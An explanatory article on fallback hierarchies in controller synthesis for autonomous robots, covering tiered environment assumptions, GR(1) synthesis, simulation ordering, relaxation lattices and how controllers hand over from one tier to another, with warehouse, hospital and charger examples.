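# Fallback hierarchies for autonomous systems: stepping down when environment assumptions break and back up when they hold again

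## What a fallback hierarchy is and why a guarantee depends on its assumptions

A fallback hierarchy is a way of designing an autonomous system, such as a warehouse robot or a driverless car, around several ranked strategies. The top strategy achieves the most but depends on the strongest assumptions about the environment. Each strategy below it achieves less but depends on weaker assumptions. When the current strategy's assumptions fail, the system steps down to one that still works, which engineers call graceful degradation. When conditions improve, it steps back up without stopping, which is called progressive enhancement. Fallback hierarchies are used in robotics, aircraft and automated driving. Much of the theory behind them concerns what a designer can still guarantee about a system when its environment no longer matches the design assumptions.

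*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the design with an automated warehouse. Mobile robots carry products from a supply area to storage slots, collect products from the slots to fill orders, and take the finished orders to a delivery area. The owner wants a steady stream of complete orders, which is possible as long as every product eventually comes into stock, the slots work, and the robots reach their destinations. These assumptions usually hold, but suppliers sometimes run short, slots report the wrong stock level or jam while releasing an item, and a robot whose wheels slip can end up in the wrong place.

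So the designer writes down weaker goals as well, each with a shorter list of things that must go right:

| Tier | Goal | What the world must do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Keep delivering complete orders | Every product eventually comes into stock; the slots report correct stock levels and do not jam; the robot reliably reaches every place it needs |
| 2 | Keep delivering orders that have at least one product in stock, even if incomplete | At least one product eventually comes into stock; at least one slot reports correctly and does not jam; the robot moves reliably |
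| 1 | Keep moving supplies into storage | The robot moves reliably between the supply area and the slots |
| 0 | None | Nothing |

Each entry in the right-hand column is an environment assumption, a statement about how the world will behave that a strategy's guarantee depends on. A tier is one level of the hierarchy, consisting of a model of the environment, a goal, and a controller that achieves the goal in that model. If a single slot jams, the system can no longer complete orders containing its product, but it can keep delivering the rest at tier 2. If every slot fails, it can still operate at tier 1, clearing the supply area until an engineer arrives. The functional level is the highest tier whose model still fits everything observed and whose controller is active.

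In the 2014 framework, tier 0 has the goal "true", which any behaviour satisfies, and its controller permits every action at every moment. This means the system always has a tier to fall back to, whatever happens, but tier 0 doesn't guarantee a safe stop. A designer who wants the robot to stand still when the higher tiers fail has to write that into tier 1.

### Why a single strategy is brittle

The obvious alternative is to run only the best strategy and raise an alarm when something goes wrong. The trouble lies in the form of the guarantee, which reads "if the assumptions hold, the system meets its goal". Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, gave an example that fits in two lines. A system serves two clients:

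- Assumption: the clients never send requests at the same moment.
- Guarantee: every request gets an immediate grant, and the system never gives both clients a grant at the same moment.

Suppose both clients send a request at step 5. This makes the assumption false for the run, and nothing that happens later can change that. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. A controller therefore satisfies the specification if it drops one of the two requests and then carries on as normal, but also if it never grants anything again. As Bloem and colleagues pointed out, a design tool that looks for the smallest circuit may use this freedom and produce the useless controller without anyone intending it.

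Their larger example is a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When a 101st plane arrives, the system may stop serving planes altogether and still count as correct, because it violates the specification only if it misses its goal while the assumption holds. Ignoring the extra plane or answering everyone a little more slowly would obviously be better, but the specification doesn't rank these responses any higher. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) still starts from the same observation, that a controller may behave arbitrarily after a violation.

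An alarm does not repair this, because it tells the system that the guarantee has lapsed and leaves open what to do next from wherever the robot happens to be. A hierarchy keeps other conditional guarantees in reserve. Write A₃ for the assumptions of tier 3 and G₃ for its goal, and likewise for the tiers below. The warehouse then has

A₃ → G₃,  A₂ → G₂,  A₁ → G₁,

where A₃ implies A₂ and A₂ implies A₁. When a jammed slot makes A₃ false, the first statement becomes empty, but A₂ may well still be true, and then the second statement has as much force as it ever had. (The controllers must also be compatible, so that nothing tier 3 did earlier has spoiled tier 2's strategy.)

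A system that relied only on the weakest assumptions could guarantee very little, even though its assumptions would never break. A warehouse that plans for permanently jammed slots, for example, can never promise to fill an order. D'Ippolito and colleagues argued that a single model covering everything that might happen would be intractable both to write and to compute with. Designers therefore have to leave things out, and using several models lets them leave out a different amount in each.

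### State machines, controllers and simulation

The theory describes both the environment and the system as state machines, each with a finite set of states and a set of labelled steps between them. In their worked examples, D’Ippolito and colleagues reduce the warehouse to a robot and three places in a row: west, middle and east. The robot picks products up in the east and puts them down in the west. In the most optimistic model, the step "move east" taken from the west always leads to the middle. The model includes the assumption that movement is reliable only implicitly, by leaving out any step where that move leads elsewhere.

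The system chooses its controlled actions, which are moving, picking up and putting down. It can only observe monitored actions, such as whether a pick-up succeeded. A controller is a rule that chooses the next action from what the system has observed so far. For example, part of a controller might be "Starting in the west, move east twice, then pick up." The robot in this example cannot sense its location, so the controller has to infer it from past moves, which is sound only while the map is right.

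Controller synthesis means computing such a rule automatically from an environment model and a goal, so that the system meets the goal whenever the model is accurate. The problem goes back to the logician Alonzo Church. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) treats it as a game. At each turn the environment picks an input and the system picks a response, and the system wins if the whole infinite play satisfies the specification. A strategy that wins against every sequence of inputs is a controller. If no such strategy exists, the specification is unrealizable, and the designer must either weaken the goal or make stronger assumptions about the environment.

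Goals come in two kinds. A safety goal requires that something bad never happens, for example that the robot never tries to pick up a product while it is already holding one. A breach happens at a definite moment, and nothing that follows can undo it. A liveness goal requires that something good eventually happens, or keeps happening, as in "the robot keeps delivering products". No finite stretch of behaviour can breach a liveness goal, because the next delivery may still come. The same distinction determines whether an observer can detect that an assumption has failed. An observer can see "the slot never jams" fail, but not "every product eventually comes into stock", because a missing product may still arrive. One way around this is to add a deadline, which turns a liveness goal into a safety goal. The 2014 robot, for example, had to complete a successful pick-up and a successful put-down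 within a fixed count of its own actions.

Synthesis from unrestricted temporal logic (the usual language for statements about "always" and "eventually") takes time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. Much practical work therefore uses a restricted class called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. Its core has the form

(□◇p₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇pₘ) → (□◇q₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇qₙ),

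where □◇p means "p is true again and again, for ever". The conditions on the left are assumptions about the environment and those on the right are guarantees by the system. For a design with N states, Bloem and colleagues showed in the 2011 paper that the effort grows at most in proportion to m·n·N², measured in operations on whole sets of states. That is polynomial in N, though N itself can explode when a designer assembles the specification from many parts.

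*Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) gives the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that must visit every room again and again, provided that every door opens again and again. With three doors and four rooms, the formula has three assumptions and four guarantees. If one door stays shut forever, the left side of the formula is false, so the formula is true even if the robot stays in its dock and visits no room.

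The robot can also make the left side false itself. It might park against a door so that the door can never open, which satisfies the formula without any cleaning. The 2014 paper on assumptions compares this to a football coach who promises a win provided that no player gets hurt, then injures one of the players shortly before the end. GR(1) tools partly prevent this by requiring the system to keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment has broken a safety assumption. They do not stop the parked robot, because the assumption it breaks is a liveness assumption. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, published in 2019, belongs to a line of research that tries to exclude such controllers. The problem remains when tiers are stacked, because a controller that can break its own tier's assumptions can miss that tier's goal and still satisfy the tier's formula. The designer therefore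 has to rule this out at each tier.

The last term needed is simulation. One state machine simulates another if it can match every step the other can take. For example, two maps of the three places might differ on what happens when the robot tries to move east from the west. In the optimistic map, it always reaches the middle. In the more realistic map, it either reaches the middle or stays in the west. The realistic map simulates the optimistic one because it contains every step the optimistic map contains, but the optimistic map does not simulate the realistic one because it has no step in which the robot fails to leave the west.

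In a fallback hierarchy, the lower tier simulates the higher tier. The lower environment model allows everything the higher one allows and usually more, so it assumes less. The framework requires the same relation between controllers, so a higher controller never does anything a lower one would not allow. The introduction to the 2014 paper describes this correctly, but the paper's formal definition of simulation swaps the two machines, and its definition of the planning step reverses the order of the controllers given a few paragraphs earlier.

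### Where the idea came from

Software engineers first used ranked alternatives to guard against programming mistakes. In *System structure for software fault tolerance*, Randell (1975) proposed the recovery block to handle leftover design errors as well as occasional hardware malfunctions. The programmer writes a primary version of a routine, one or more alternates, and an acceptance test. The computer runs the primary version and tests the result. If the result fails the test, or the routine crashes or overruns its time limit, the computer restores the data to their earlier state and tries the next alternate.

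The alternates can have different goals, ranked from most to least desirable. *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Melliar-Smith, 1983), a report for NASA, gives the example of a program that must add an item to a list. The first two alternates try to do so by different methods. The third gives up the item and keeps the list, the fourth gives up the list and keeps the item, and the fifth produces an empty list, with a suitable warning in each of these three cases. The report also includes a suggestion from NASA staff to keep an older, thoroughly validated flight-control program as the alternate while a newer one runs as the primary. The later Simplex architecture is similar in spirit, with an unproven main controller and a verified backup.

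Two features of recovery blocks do not carry over to a robot. First, a computer can restore its memory, but a robot cannot undo dropping a parcel, so its fallback strategy has to start from whatever situation the failed strategy left behind. Second, the alternates in a recovery block must all pass the same acceptance test, written from one specification. Melliar-Smith noted that testing, formal proof and recovery blocks share exactly one assumption, that the specification is correct. If the specification is wrong about the world, switching to another program written to meet it is little help.

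Herlihy and Wing (1991) came closer to the present idea with the relaxation lattice, a family of specifications indexed by sets of constraints. A program follows the preferred specification while it can satisfy the strongest set of constraints, and a weaker one when a change in the environment makes some of them unattainable. The term "progressive enhancement" comes from web design, where it means building a page that works in any browser and then adding features for browsers that can handle them. But a browser's abilities seldom change during a visit, whereas a warehouse can lose and regain a storage slot several times in a day.

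D'Ippolito and colleagues combined stepping down and stepping back up in one framework and stated conditions under which the guarantees hold through the switching. They wrote that earlier designs for adaptive systems allowed only one environment model, which fixed the level of risk and the achievable goals in advance. Their evidence is a proof sketch and three versions of the three-place robot, which they ran against simulated environments. They named a real machine as the next step. *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior* (Ciolek, D'Ippolito and colleagues, 2020) then applied the idea to automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions. There too, a single model had tied designers to one set of assumptions and one goal.

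### Broken assumptions and broken components

Older work on fault tolerance dealt mostly with faulty parts, such as a chip, a sensor or a routine with a bug. But an environment assumption can fail while every part works. In the robot example, the middle place is sunken, so the robot sometimes overshoots it on the way in and fails to climb out again. The motors and wheels work as intended, but the map is wrong. A part can also break without affecting any assumption in use. If a second storage slot jams while the warehouse is running at tier 2, nothing changes as long as one working slot still has a product to supply.

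The same event is often both a component failure and a broken assumption, depending on where the designer draws the boundary of the system. A maintenance engineer would call a jammed slot a failed component, but the robot's controller treats the slot as part of the environment, so the jam contradicts a statement in the tier 3 model. As a working rule, a component failure breaks an assumption when the active tier's model leaves that failure out. Redundancy raises the number of failures a system can tolerate, but there is still a limit. Three computers that vote can outvote one faulty member but not two. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007), in *Graceful degradation via versions*, observed that fault-tolerant systems typically assume a limit on the number of simultaneous failures, which is sometimes exceeded in practice.

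The environment can also cause parts to fail. Ciolek and colleagues described a robot that has to cross a row of three grid cells, preferably without getting scratched. In the most optimistic model, walking and running always succeed. In the next, the robot gets across but may be scratched. In the least optimistic model, walking may be impossible and running may break the robot. A controller that makes the robot run because it is designed around the most optimistic model can therefore break the robot, and stepping down to a lower tier won't help after that because the lower tiers need a working robot too.

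Every tier depends on some of the same components. Tier 0 assumes nothing about the environment, but the hierarchy still assumes a working computer, and the 2014 guarantee also requires that computer to be fast enough never to delay the environment it reacts to.

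## Writing down the assumptions and ranking them into tiers

A designer usually starts from the owner's goal and asks what could make the system miss it. Each answer gives an assumption, which is that this problem won't occur. Some assumptions are easy to find because somebody wrote them down. Others, like reliable movement in the three-place map, are implicit in the steps the model leaves out, so the designer has to ask what else could happen at each step of the model.

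From there the procedure is a loop:

1. Remove one assumption, or replace it with a weaker version. This adds steps to the model.
2. Find the strongest goal that a controller can still guarantee in the enlarged model.
3. Record the model and the goal as a new tier, and start again from that model.

Controller synthesis helps with the second step, because the tool reports when no controller exists for a goal.

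D'Ippolito and colleagues ended up with three such pairs for their three-place robot. In the top model, every move ends where it should, and the robot must complete a pick-up and a put-down within six actions. A round trip takes exactly six: two moves east, a pick-up, two moves west and a put-down.

The second model lets moves go wrong around the sunken middle place. The robot might now be stuck there for ever, so no controller can guarantee a delivery. It can still guarantee never to pick up in the west and never to put down in the east. For this it doesn't need to know exactly where it is, because a move never carries it in the opposite direction. After one move east from the west it must be in the middle or the east. (The code printed beside this description also lets the robot stay in the west. With that version no number of eastward moves would prove that it had left.)

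In the third model, a move can end anywhere, and pick-ups and put-downs can fail even in the right places. The robot can no longer infer its location, so the goal is reduced to never picking up with full hands and never putting down with empty ones. The robot can meet this goal by keeping a record of which actions succeeded.

### How far to weaken an assumption

A designer can weaken an assumption without dropping it. Instead of "the assumption always holds", the designer can write "it has failed at most three times so far" or "it has failed at most k times in the last b cycles". In *Specification and Reactive Synthesis of Robust Controllers*, Pandya and Wakankar (2019) described such intermediate versions, ordered them by logical implication, and showed that a weaker version gives a more robust controller. They advise picking the weakest version for which a controller still exists.

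The same advice applies to the top tier, where designers often assume more than they need. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (Brenguier, 2018) gives the example of a sender on a network that loses packets. If the sender repeats each packet until an acknowledgement arrives, the designer needs to assume only that a packet sent again and again eventually gets through. The stronger assumption that the network never loses two packets in a row is unnecessary.

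The weaker assumption is a liveness assumption, though, so no observer can see it fail. A designer who wants a fallback hierarchy to step down when the network fails has to put some limit back in, such as "at least one of every twenty attempts succeeds".

Brenguier also looked at which assumptions are worth considering. Assuming that the goal will be met is always sufficient, but useless. A more practical filter accepts only assumptions that the environment can keep whatever the controller does. This excludes assumptions that the controller could break itself, such as the open doors in the vacuum cleaner example.

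### Working from the top or from the bottom

In the 2014 framework, a designer can start with a strong goal and weaken it until a realistic model supports it, or start with a realistic model and idealise it until it supports the strong goal. In both cases, the controllers are computed from the bottom up.

D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues (2015) built the tiers from the bottom up for a robot that surveys regions of a city, the second example in *Robust Degradation and Enhancement of Robot Mission Behaviour in Unpredictable Environments*. The full mission was unachievable in the realistic model, so they found a weak requirement that the model did support, and added more idealised models above it.

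Working down from the ideal model keeps the owner's goal in view, but each new model tends to contain only the failures that someone thought of while looking at the ideal one. Working up from the realistic model avoids unnecessary idealisations, because the designer adds an assumption only when it allows a stronger goal. However, the designer has to start by writing the realistic model, which is the hardest one to write.

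It seems sensible to use both passes, first top-down to produce the list of assumptions and then bottom-up to prune it. For each tier, the designer tries to synthesize a controller for that tier's goal in the model one level down. If one exists, the tier's extra assumption was unnecessary.

Whichever way the designer works, the framework requires all the models to use the same set of actions and to agree on which ones the system chooses and which it only observes. If the realistic model includes an event called "damage", the optimistic model has to list that event too, even though it can never happen there. Otherwise the two models could not be compared step by step.

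### The ordering rule

Each lower model must allow everything the model above it allows. Write M₃ for the environment model of tier 3, and B(M₃) for the set of behaviours it permits. The rule then implies

B(M₃) ⊆ B(M₂) ⊆ B(M₁) ⊆ B(M₀).

Suppose the system observes a sequence of events w that M₂ does not permit. M₃ does not permit w either, because M₂ permits everything that M₃ does. The system therefore has to give up tiers 2 and 3 together. In the 2015 implementation, an inconsistency at tier i disables tier i and every tier above it.

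A sequence that contradicts M₃ may or may not contradict M₂, so the software has to look for the highest model that still fits the sequence, and a single event can take the system down several tiers at once.

Removing an assumption only adds steps to a model, so the loop described above produces the right order automatically. The order can go wrong when a designer writes the lower model from scratch and makes it more pessimistic instead of more permissive. Suppose the upper map has the robot always stop in the middle when it moves east from the west, and the lower map has it always overshoot to the east. The lower map is not weaker, because it excludes the normal outcome. A robot that stopped in the middle would contradict the lower map while still fitting the upper one. The lower map has to include both outcomes. The 2015 tool catches this error before the system runs by checking that each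 model simulates the one above it.

### What a single chain gives up

A chain suits assumptions that are stronger and weaker versions of one statement. In the warehouse example, "every slot works" implies "at least one slot works", so little is lost by ranking them. Ranking causes problems when the assumptions concern unrelated things.

Take an invented example, a hospital robot that delivers medicines. It relies on three assumptions, and each one buys a different part of the service:

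- The lift comes when called, so the robot can serve other floors.
- The wireless network is up, so it can accept new orders.
- The corridors are clear, so it can deliver on time.

If none of the three assumptions holds, the robot can still deliver what it is carrying to rooms on its current floor, but with no guarantee of when. In general, k independent assumptions can hold or fail in 2ᵏ combinations, which is eight here. A chain that drops one assumption at a time has only k + 1 levels, which is four here. Suppose the designer drops the assumption of clear corridors first, then the network, then the lift.

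| What still holds | What the chain's best valid tier relies on | Achievable service that the chain gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Lift, network, corridors | Lift, network, corridors | None |
| Lift, network | Lift, network | None |
| Lift, corridors | Lift | Punctuality |
| Lift | Lift | None |
| Network, corridors | Nothing | New orders, punctuality |
| Network | Nothing | New orders |
| Corridors | Nothing | Punctuality |
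| Nothing | Nothing | None |

The chain works badly in the fifth row, where only the lift has broken down. The robot could still accept new orders for its own floor and deliver them on time, but every tier above the bottom relies on the lift, so the robot drops to the bottom tier and guarantees neither. The chain fits the situation exactly in four of the eight rows. With ten independent assumptions, it would fit 11 of 1,024 combinations.

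No ordering of the assumptions avoids this, but some do much less harm. The robot is on the bottom tier exactly when the assumption kept until last has failed. Suppose the lift is out 1% of the time, the network is down 2%, and the corridors are crowded 10%, all independently. The chain in the table then spends 1% of its time at the bottom, while a chain that kept clear corridors until last would spend 10% there. (Both would spend about 87% at the top, which needs all three assumptions.) So, other things being equal, the designer should drop assumptions in order from least to most reliable.

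This calculation depends on whether the assumptions fail independently. If only a power cut ever stops the lift, and a power cut always takes the network down too, then "network without lift" never occurs and a chain loses nothing by leaving it out. Every goal may also need the same assumption, as every useful warehouse goal needs a robot that moves.

Even versions of the same assumption cannot always be ranked by strength. "At most three failures so far" and "at most one failure in the last ten cycles" are both weaker than "no failures", but neither implies the other. Three failures in quick succession satisfy only the first, and one failure every twenty cycles eventually satisfies only the second. In experiments with a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which device may use a shared line, Pandya and Wakankar found controllers that did equally well on average over random inputs but met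 their commitment on different sets of inputs, neither of which contained the other.

There may also be no single best assumption to put at a given level. In a simplified version of one of Brenguier's examples, a system sends one of two requests and needs the matching reply. It is enough to assume that the environment answers the first request properly, since the system can then always send that one. Assuming the same of the second request instead is also enough, and neither assumption implies the other. Brenguier used the example to refute an earlier claim that a unique minimal assumption of this kind always exists. Some problems have infinitely many optimal assumptions. A designer who ranks such assumptions must choose the order, because logic alone doesn't determine it.

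### Relaxation lattices

The alternative is to give up the single row and keep a specification for each combination of assumptions. Herlihy and Wing developed this approach in *Specifying graceful degradation* (1991; first conference version 1987) for a large class of programs, including distributed ones. In their relaxation lattice, a larger set of constraints gives a stricter specification. A lattice is a partial order, so two elements may have no ranking between them, but they always have a nearest common element above and another below. For sets of assumptions, these are the union and the intersection. "Lift and network" and "network and corridors" are unranked, but both lie below the full set and above "network".

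Under a weaker set of constraints, the program may also do things that Herlihy and Wing called "undesired but tolerated". In one of their examples, a queue should hand out its oldest item, but if another process has locked that item, the queue may hand out the oldest unlocked one. They applied the same method to crashed sites and broken network links, to reading a value too soon after another process wrote it, and to security breaches in which someone gains unauthorized access rights.

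The ordering rule carries over to a lattice with a small change. A broken assumption disables only the points whose sets include it, whereas in a chain it disables everything from some level up. When the hospital lift fails, four of the eight points are disabled, and the robot moves to "network and corridors", the highest of the remaining four.

A lattice defines what behaviour is acceptable at each point, but the designer must still supply a controller that achieves it. *Using Architectural Properties to Model System-Wide Graceful Degradation* (Shelton and Koopman, 2002) criticises the method because the lattice grows exponentially with the number of constraints and the designer must specify a response for every point. It proposes dividing the system into subsystems. If n components fall into largely separate groups of k, the analysis shrinks from 2ⁿ cases to roughly (n/k)·2ᵏ. For 30 components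 in groups of five, that is 192 cases instead of about a billion. The saving depends on the groups being separate, and the model covers only components that either work or stop producing output, which is a simpler problem than an environment that violates assumptions.

Most work on multi-tier controllers arranges the models in a chain. D'Ippolito and colleagues named tree-shaped arrangements as future work. *Provably-Correct Fault Tolerant Control with Delayed Information* (Yang and Ozay, 2017) starts from component failures and computes controllers for a hierarchy of fault configurations, where each model describes the system under a particular set of faults.

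Another approach ranks the goals but not the assumptions. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) uses one model of the environment and a list of objectives. At every moment the strategy must enforce each objective that it can achieve whatever the environment does, and use any cooperation from the environment to reach the others that are still possible. The paper proves that such a strategy always exists. However, the single model has to include everything that might go wrong, which separate tiers were meant to make unnecessary.

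### Choosing the lowest tier and the number of tiers

The framework supplies tier 0 automatically, so the lowest tier a designer chooses is tier 1. Tier 1 should contain whatever the system must still do when nearly everything else has failed. Lin, Kulkarni and Jhumka (2017), in *Automation of fault-tolerant graceful degradation*, take a similar approach to programs that cannot return to their full specification after a fault. These programs recover to a chosen part of the specification, such as the critical requirements.

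An elevator shows how to find that part. In *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, the paper that goes with their 2002 talk, Shelton and Koopman counted only three functions as critical: serving all floors, opening and closing the doors, and keeping passengers safe. Answering calls, lighting the indicators and shortening the wait were enhancements. Their drive controller therefore stops at every floor by default. If the dispatcher supplies a desired floor, the controller treats it as advice and skips floors where nobody is waiting. The default still takes passengers to their floors without working buttons or a dispatcher.

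Once the designer has fixed this goal, the tier 1 model should be as permissive as possible. The designer can add failures to the model until no controller can meet the goal, then remove the last one added. If the goal becomes impossible while likely failures are still missing from the model, the designer needs a more modest goal or better hardware.

D'Ippolito and colleagues set no limit on the number of tiers, but each one adds another control problem to solve, another model to keep accurate and more switches between tiers to test. If two adjacent tiers have the same goal, the upper one should be removed, because the lower one guarantees that goal under weaker assumptions. A single tier can therefore cover many combinations of failures. The elevator for a ten-floor building has 124 components. Twelve must always work and 91 are optional, which leaves 21 whose failures need examining, in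 about two million combinations. By Shelton and Koopman's rules, the elevator can still serve every floor in 60,073 of those combinations, so one tier with that goal covers them all.

A tier's value is roughly the share of time the system would spend in it, multiplied by how much better its goal is than that of the tier below. In the hospital chain, the robot would spend about 9.7% of its time in the tier that relies on the lift and the network, and about 2%, or nearly half an hour a day, in the tier that relies on the lift alone. During that half hour it could still carry its load to other floors, and whether that justifies another controller depends on what the load is.

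The same calculation can justify a branch. Adding the point "network and corridors" to the chain would cover about 88% of the time that the lift is out, with one extra controller instead of the four needed to complete the lattice. A branched hierarchy can have ties, however. If it has a tier for the lift alone and one for the network alone, but none for the two together, then both tiers apply when the lift and the network work and the corridors are crowded, and the ordering doesn't determine which to use. The designer can prevent such ties by making the union of any two tiers' assumptions a tier as well. The hospital chain with its added branch already meets this condition.

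These estimates require failure rates, which designers often don't have for assumptions that rarely break. Those rare failures can do serious damage, so a tier that prevents injury may be worth including even if the system almost never uses it.

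## Building controllers that can take over from one another

Once every tier has a model and a goal, each needs a controller. Controllers that a tool builds one tier at a time might not work together. When an assumption breaks, the lower controller has to start from whatever state the higher one left the system in, and it may be unable to reach its goal from there.

D'Ippolito and colleagues prevent this by letting a higher controller take an action only if every lower controller would also permit it at that moment. In the terms introduced earlier, each lower controller must simulate all the controllers above it. A controller can permit several actions at once, in which case the software that runs it chooses among them. In their 2015 implementation, the choice is random.

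While the system runs, every active controller tracks events, and the highest one chooses the actions. It never takes an action that a lower controller would have forbidden, so the lower controller could have produced the same history itself. The lower controller can therefore take over at any point and continue from its current state.

### Two routes to a charger

D’Ippolito and colleagues rejected the requirement that the higher goal simply imply the lower one. They considered it too weak because two tiers may pursue the same lower goal by different strategies.

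A robot stands at a junction with enough charge for seven moves, and it has to move every turn. Two corridors lead to the charger:

- The north corridor takes four moves. It passes a parcel shelf after the first move and has a door just before the charger.
- The south corridor takes five moves and has no door.

Tier 2's goal is to reach the charger with a parcel, assuming that the shelf is stocked and the door is open. Tier 1's goal is to reach the charger without either assumption. Tier 2's goal implies tier 1's, but if a tool solves the tiers separately, tier 2's controller may take the short route north while tier 1's takes the route south. Each controller is correct in its own model.

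Now suppose the door is shut. The robot finds this out after three moves, when it has charge for only four more. The other route to the charger takes eight moves, three back to the junction and five along the south corridor. By the time Tier 1's controller takes over, the robot has too little charge left for any controller to get it to the charger.

To satisfy the handover condition, the designer starts with tier 1 and designs its controller to permit every move that keeps the charger within reach even if the door is shut. The robot may take one step north, because it then has six moves left and needs exactly six to go back and round, but it may not take a second, which would leave five moves for a trip of seven. Tier 2's controller has to work within these limits. It steps north, takes a parcel, comes back and goes south, which uses all seven moves. If the shelf is empty, tier 1's controller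 can still finish the trip.

To stay safe, the robot makes seven moves instead of four, even on days when the door is open. If it had charge for only six moves, tier 1 would also have to forbid the first step north. Tier 2 would then have no compatible controller, although each tier could still be solved separately.

The handover condition also means that one goal need not imply another. A higher controller takes only actions that the lower ones permit, so while its model holds, it meets their goals as well as its own. In the three-place robot, the top controller completes a delivery within six actions and never picks up in the west, even though the first goal doesn't imply the second.

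### Synthesis from the bottom up

The procedure for building such a stack has four steps:

1. Start with tier 0, whose controller C₀ permits every action.
2. Go up one tier and combine its environment model Mᵢ with the controller below, Cᵢ₋₁. The two machines run side by side, and an action they share can happen only when both allow it.
3. Look for a controller Cᵢ that achieves the tier's goal Gᵢ in the combined machine, Mᵢ ∥ Cᵢ₋₁.
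4. If one exists, add it to the stack and return to step 2. If not, stop.

The combined machine contains only behaviour that the lower controller permits, so any controller found in step 3 satisfies the handover condition. The condition also holds for higher tiers, because C₃ stays within C₂, which stays within C₁. The synthesis tool needs no special support for tiers.

If a tier has no solution, the procedure doesn't attempt the tiers above it, because they depend on it. The system can still start with the tiers it has, and it may be able to add the missing ones later from a different state.

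D'Ippolito and colleagues used this procedure for the robot that surveys regions of a city. Its four goals were:

- **Tier 1:** avoid a certain kind of damage.
- **Tier 2:** collect a particular reward and return to base, again and again.
- **Tier 3:** do so within seven actions each time.
- **Tier 4:** collect at least one of two other rewards as well, again and again.

The damage can happen in region 4. Tier 1 assumes that movement is unreliable and that a robot sent to region 3 may arrive in region 4, so its controller never allows a trip to region 3. The upper three tiers assume reliable movement, which would make region 3 safe to visit, but they are also barred from going there. The tool computed the whole stack, a machine with 2,427 states, in about three seconds on a laptop, though a map of five regions is a small problem.

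*Dynamic Hierarchical Reactive Controller Synthesis* (Schmuck and Majumdar, 2015) uses "hierarchical" in a different sense, for layers that describe the same job in different detail. A robot in a six-storey building is controlled by one layer for floors, one for rooms and one for grid cells, all active at once. If the environment breaks its assumptions, the robot has not violated its specification up to that point, but it gets stuck, and the layers give it no weaker goal to pursue.

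### Most permissive controllers for safety goals

Every tier inherits the restrictions of the tiers below it, so each controller should forbid as little as possible. A controller is maximal, or most permissive, if it contains every strategy that achieves its goal.

A tool can find the maximal controller for a safety goal by working backwards from the bad states. It marks the bad states, then every state from which the system cannot avoid a marked one, and repeats this until nothing changes. The system can stay safe forever from any unmarked state. The maximal controller permits every action that is certain to lead to an unmarked state.

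This works because every safe step ends in a state from which a safe choice still exists, so the system can follow one safe strategy for a while and then switch to another. The charger example worked the same way. Its seven-move limit makes "reach the charger" a safety goal, and tier 1's maximal controller permits exactly one step north.

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023) note in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* that when the problem is already written as a graph, the calculation takes time proportional to the number of transitions. It can take much longer if the goal is a temporal logic formula. According to *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (2015), the complexity is doubly exponential for safety formulas in general, but linear for formulas that restrict only the initial state and each single step.

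### Why liveness goals have no such controller

Now suppose the robot can wait at the junction without using charge, and its goal is to reach the charger eventually, with no time limit. It can wait any finite number of turns before leaving and still succeed. A controller that contains all these strategies must permit waiting at every turn. But then it also permits waiting for ever, in which case the robot never reaches the charger.

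Zhu and De Giacomo prove in *Synthesis of Maximally Permissive Strategies for LTLf Specifications* that, for some goals, no single controller contains every successful strategy. Their example is the goal that b eventually becomes true, where the system controls b. If one controller contained every successful strategy, there would be a latest step by which it made b true, because otherwise it would permit endless delay. But a strategy that first makes b true one step later also succeeds, and the controller doesn't contain it.

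A safety violation happens at a definite step, so a controller can block the action that causes it. Endless delay has no such step, because waiting one more turn is harmless if the robot sets off afterwards.

### What the procedure misses above a liveness tier

For a liveness tier, then, the tool usually has to return a controller that omits some successful strategies, and the tiers above may need one of the omitted strategies.

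Suppose tier 1's goal is to visit the charger repeatedly, and charge is no longer a constraint. The tool might return a controller that moves the robot back and forth between the charger and the south corridor. Tier 2 assumes that someone keeps restocking the shelf, and its goal is to collect parcels repeatedly as well. The robot must enter the north corridor to reach the shelf, but tier 1's controller never allows this, so the procedure stops. A tier 1 controller that allowed one trip to the shelf between charger visits would also have met tier 1's goal, and it would have made tier 2 possible.

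The procedure is therefore incomplete above a liveness tier, as D'Ippolito and colleagues acknowledged, so it may find no stack even when one exists. It is still sound, because any stack it does build satisfies the handover condition. It can also succeed above a liveness tier. The survey robot's tier 2 has a liveness goal, and the tool found controllers for both tiers above it.

When the tool fails, a different lower controller might help. The designer can partly test this by looking for a single controller that achieves both goals in the upper tier's model, within the limits set by any safety tiers further down. If none exists, changing the lower controller won't help. Even if one does, a change might not help, because the lower tier must also be able to reach its goal under its own weaker assumptions.

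D'Ippolito and colleagues expected that many practical systems would avoid this problem by having safety goals in their lower tiers. Their three-place robot does, but in the warehouse example they used to motivate the framework, all three main goals are liveness goals, including the lowest, "keep moving supplies into storage".

The designer can avoid the problem by adding a deadline to a lower liveness goal. "Store a delivery within 50 actions" is a safety goal and has a maximal controller. However, the controller must count actions, which makes the state machine larger, and the deadline rules out any strategy that sometimes takes more than 50.

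### Three synthesis methods in one stack

D'Ippolito and colleagues built three versions of their three-place robot to show that one stack can combine different synthesis methods. The first version used backward propagation, which works back from bad states, at every tier. The second used GR(1) synthesis at tier 3 instead, which allowed them to drop the six-action limit. The third also used reactive planning at tier 1.

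| | Backward propagation | GR(1) | Reactive planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals it can handle | Safety, including deadlines | Safety and liveness | Goals that need little or no memory of past actions |
| Cost as the state machine grows | Linear | Polynomial | Linear for safety goals, using the same core algorithm as backward propagation |
| How the controller knows the current state | Infers it from past actions and events | Infers it from past actions and events | Infers it, then checks it against sensors |
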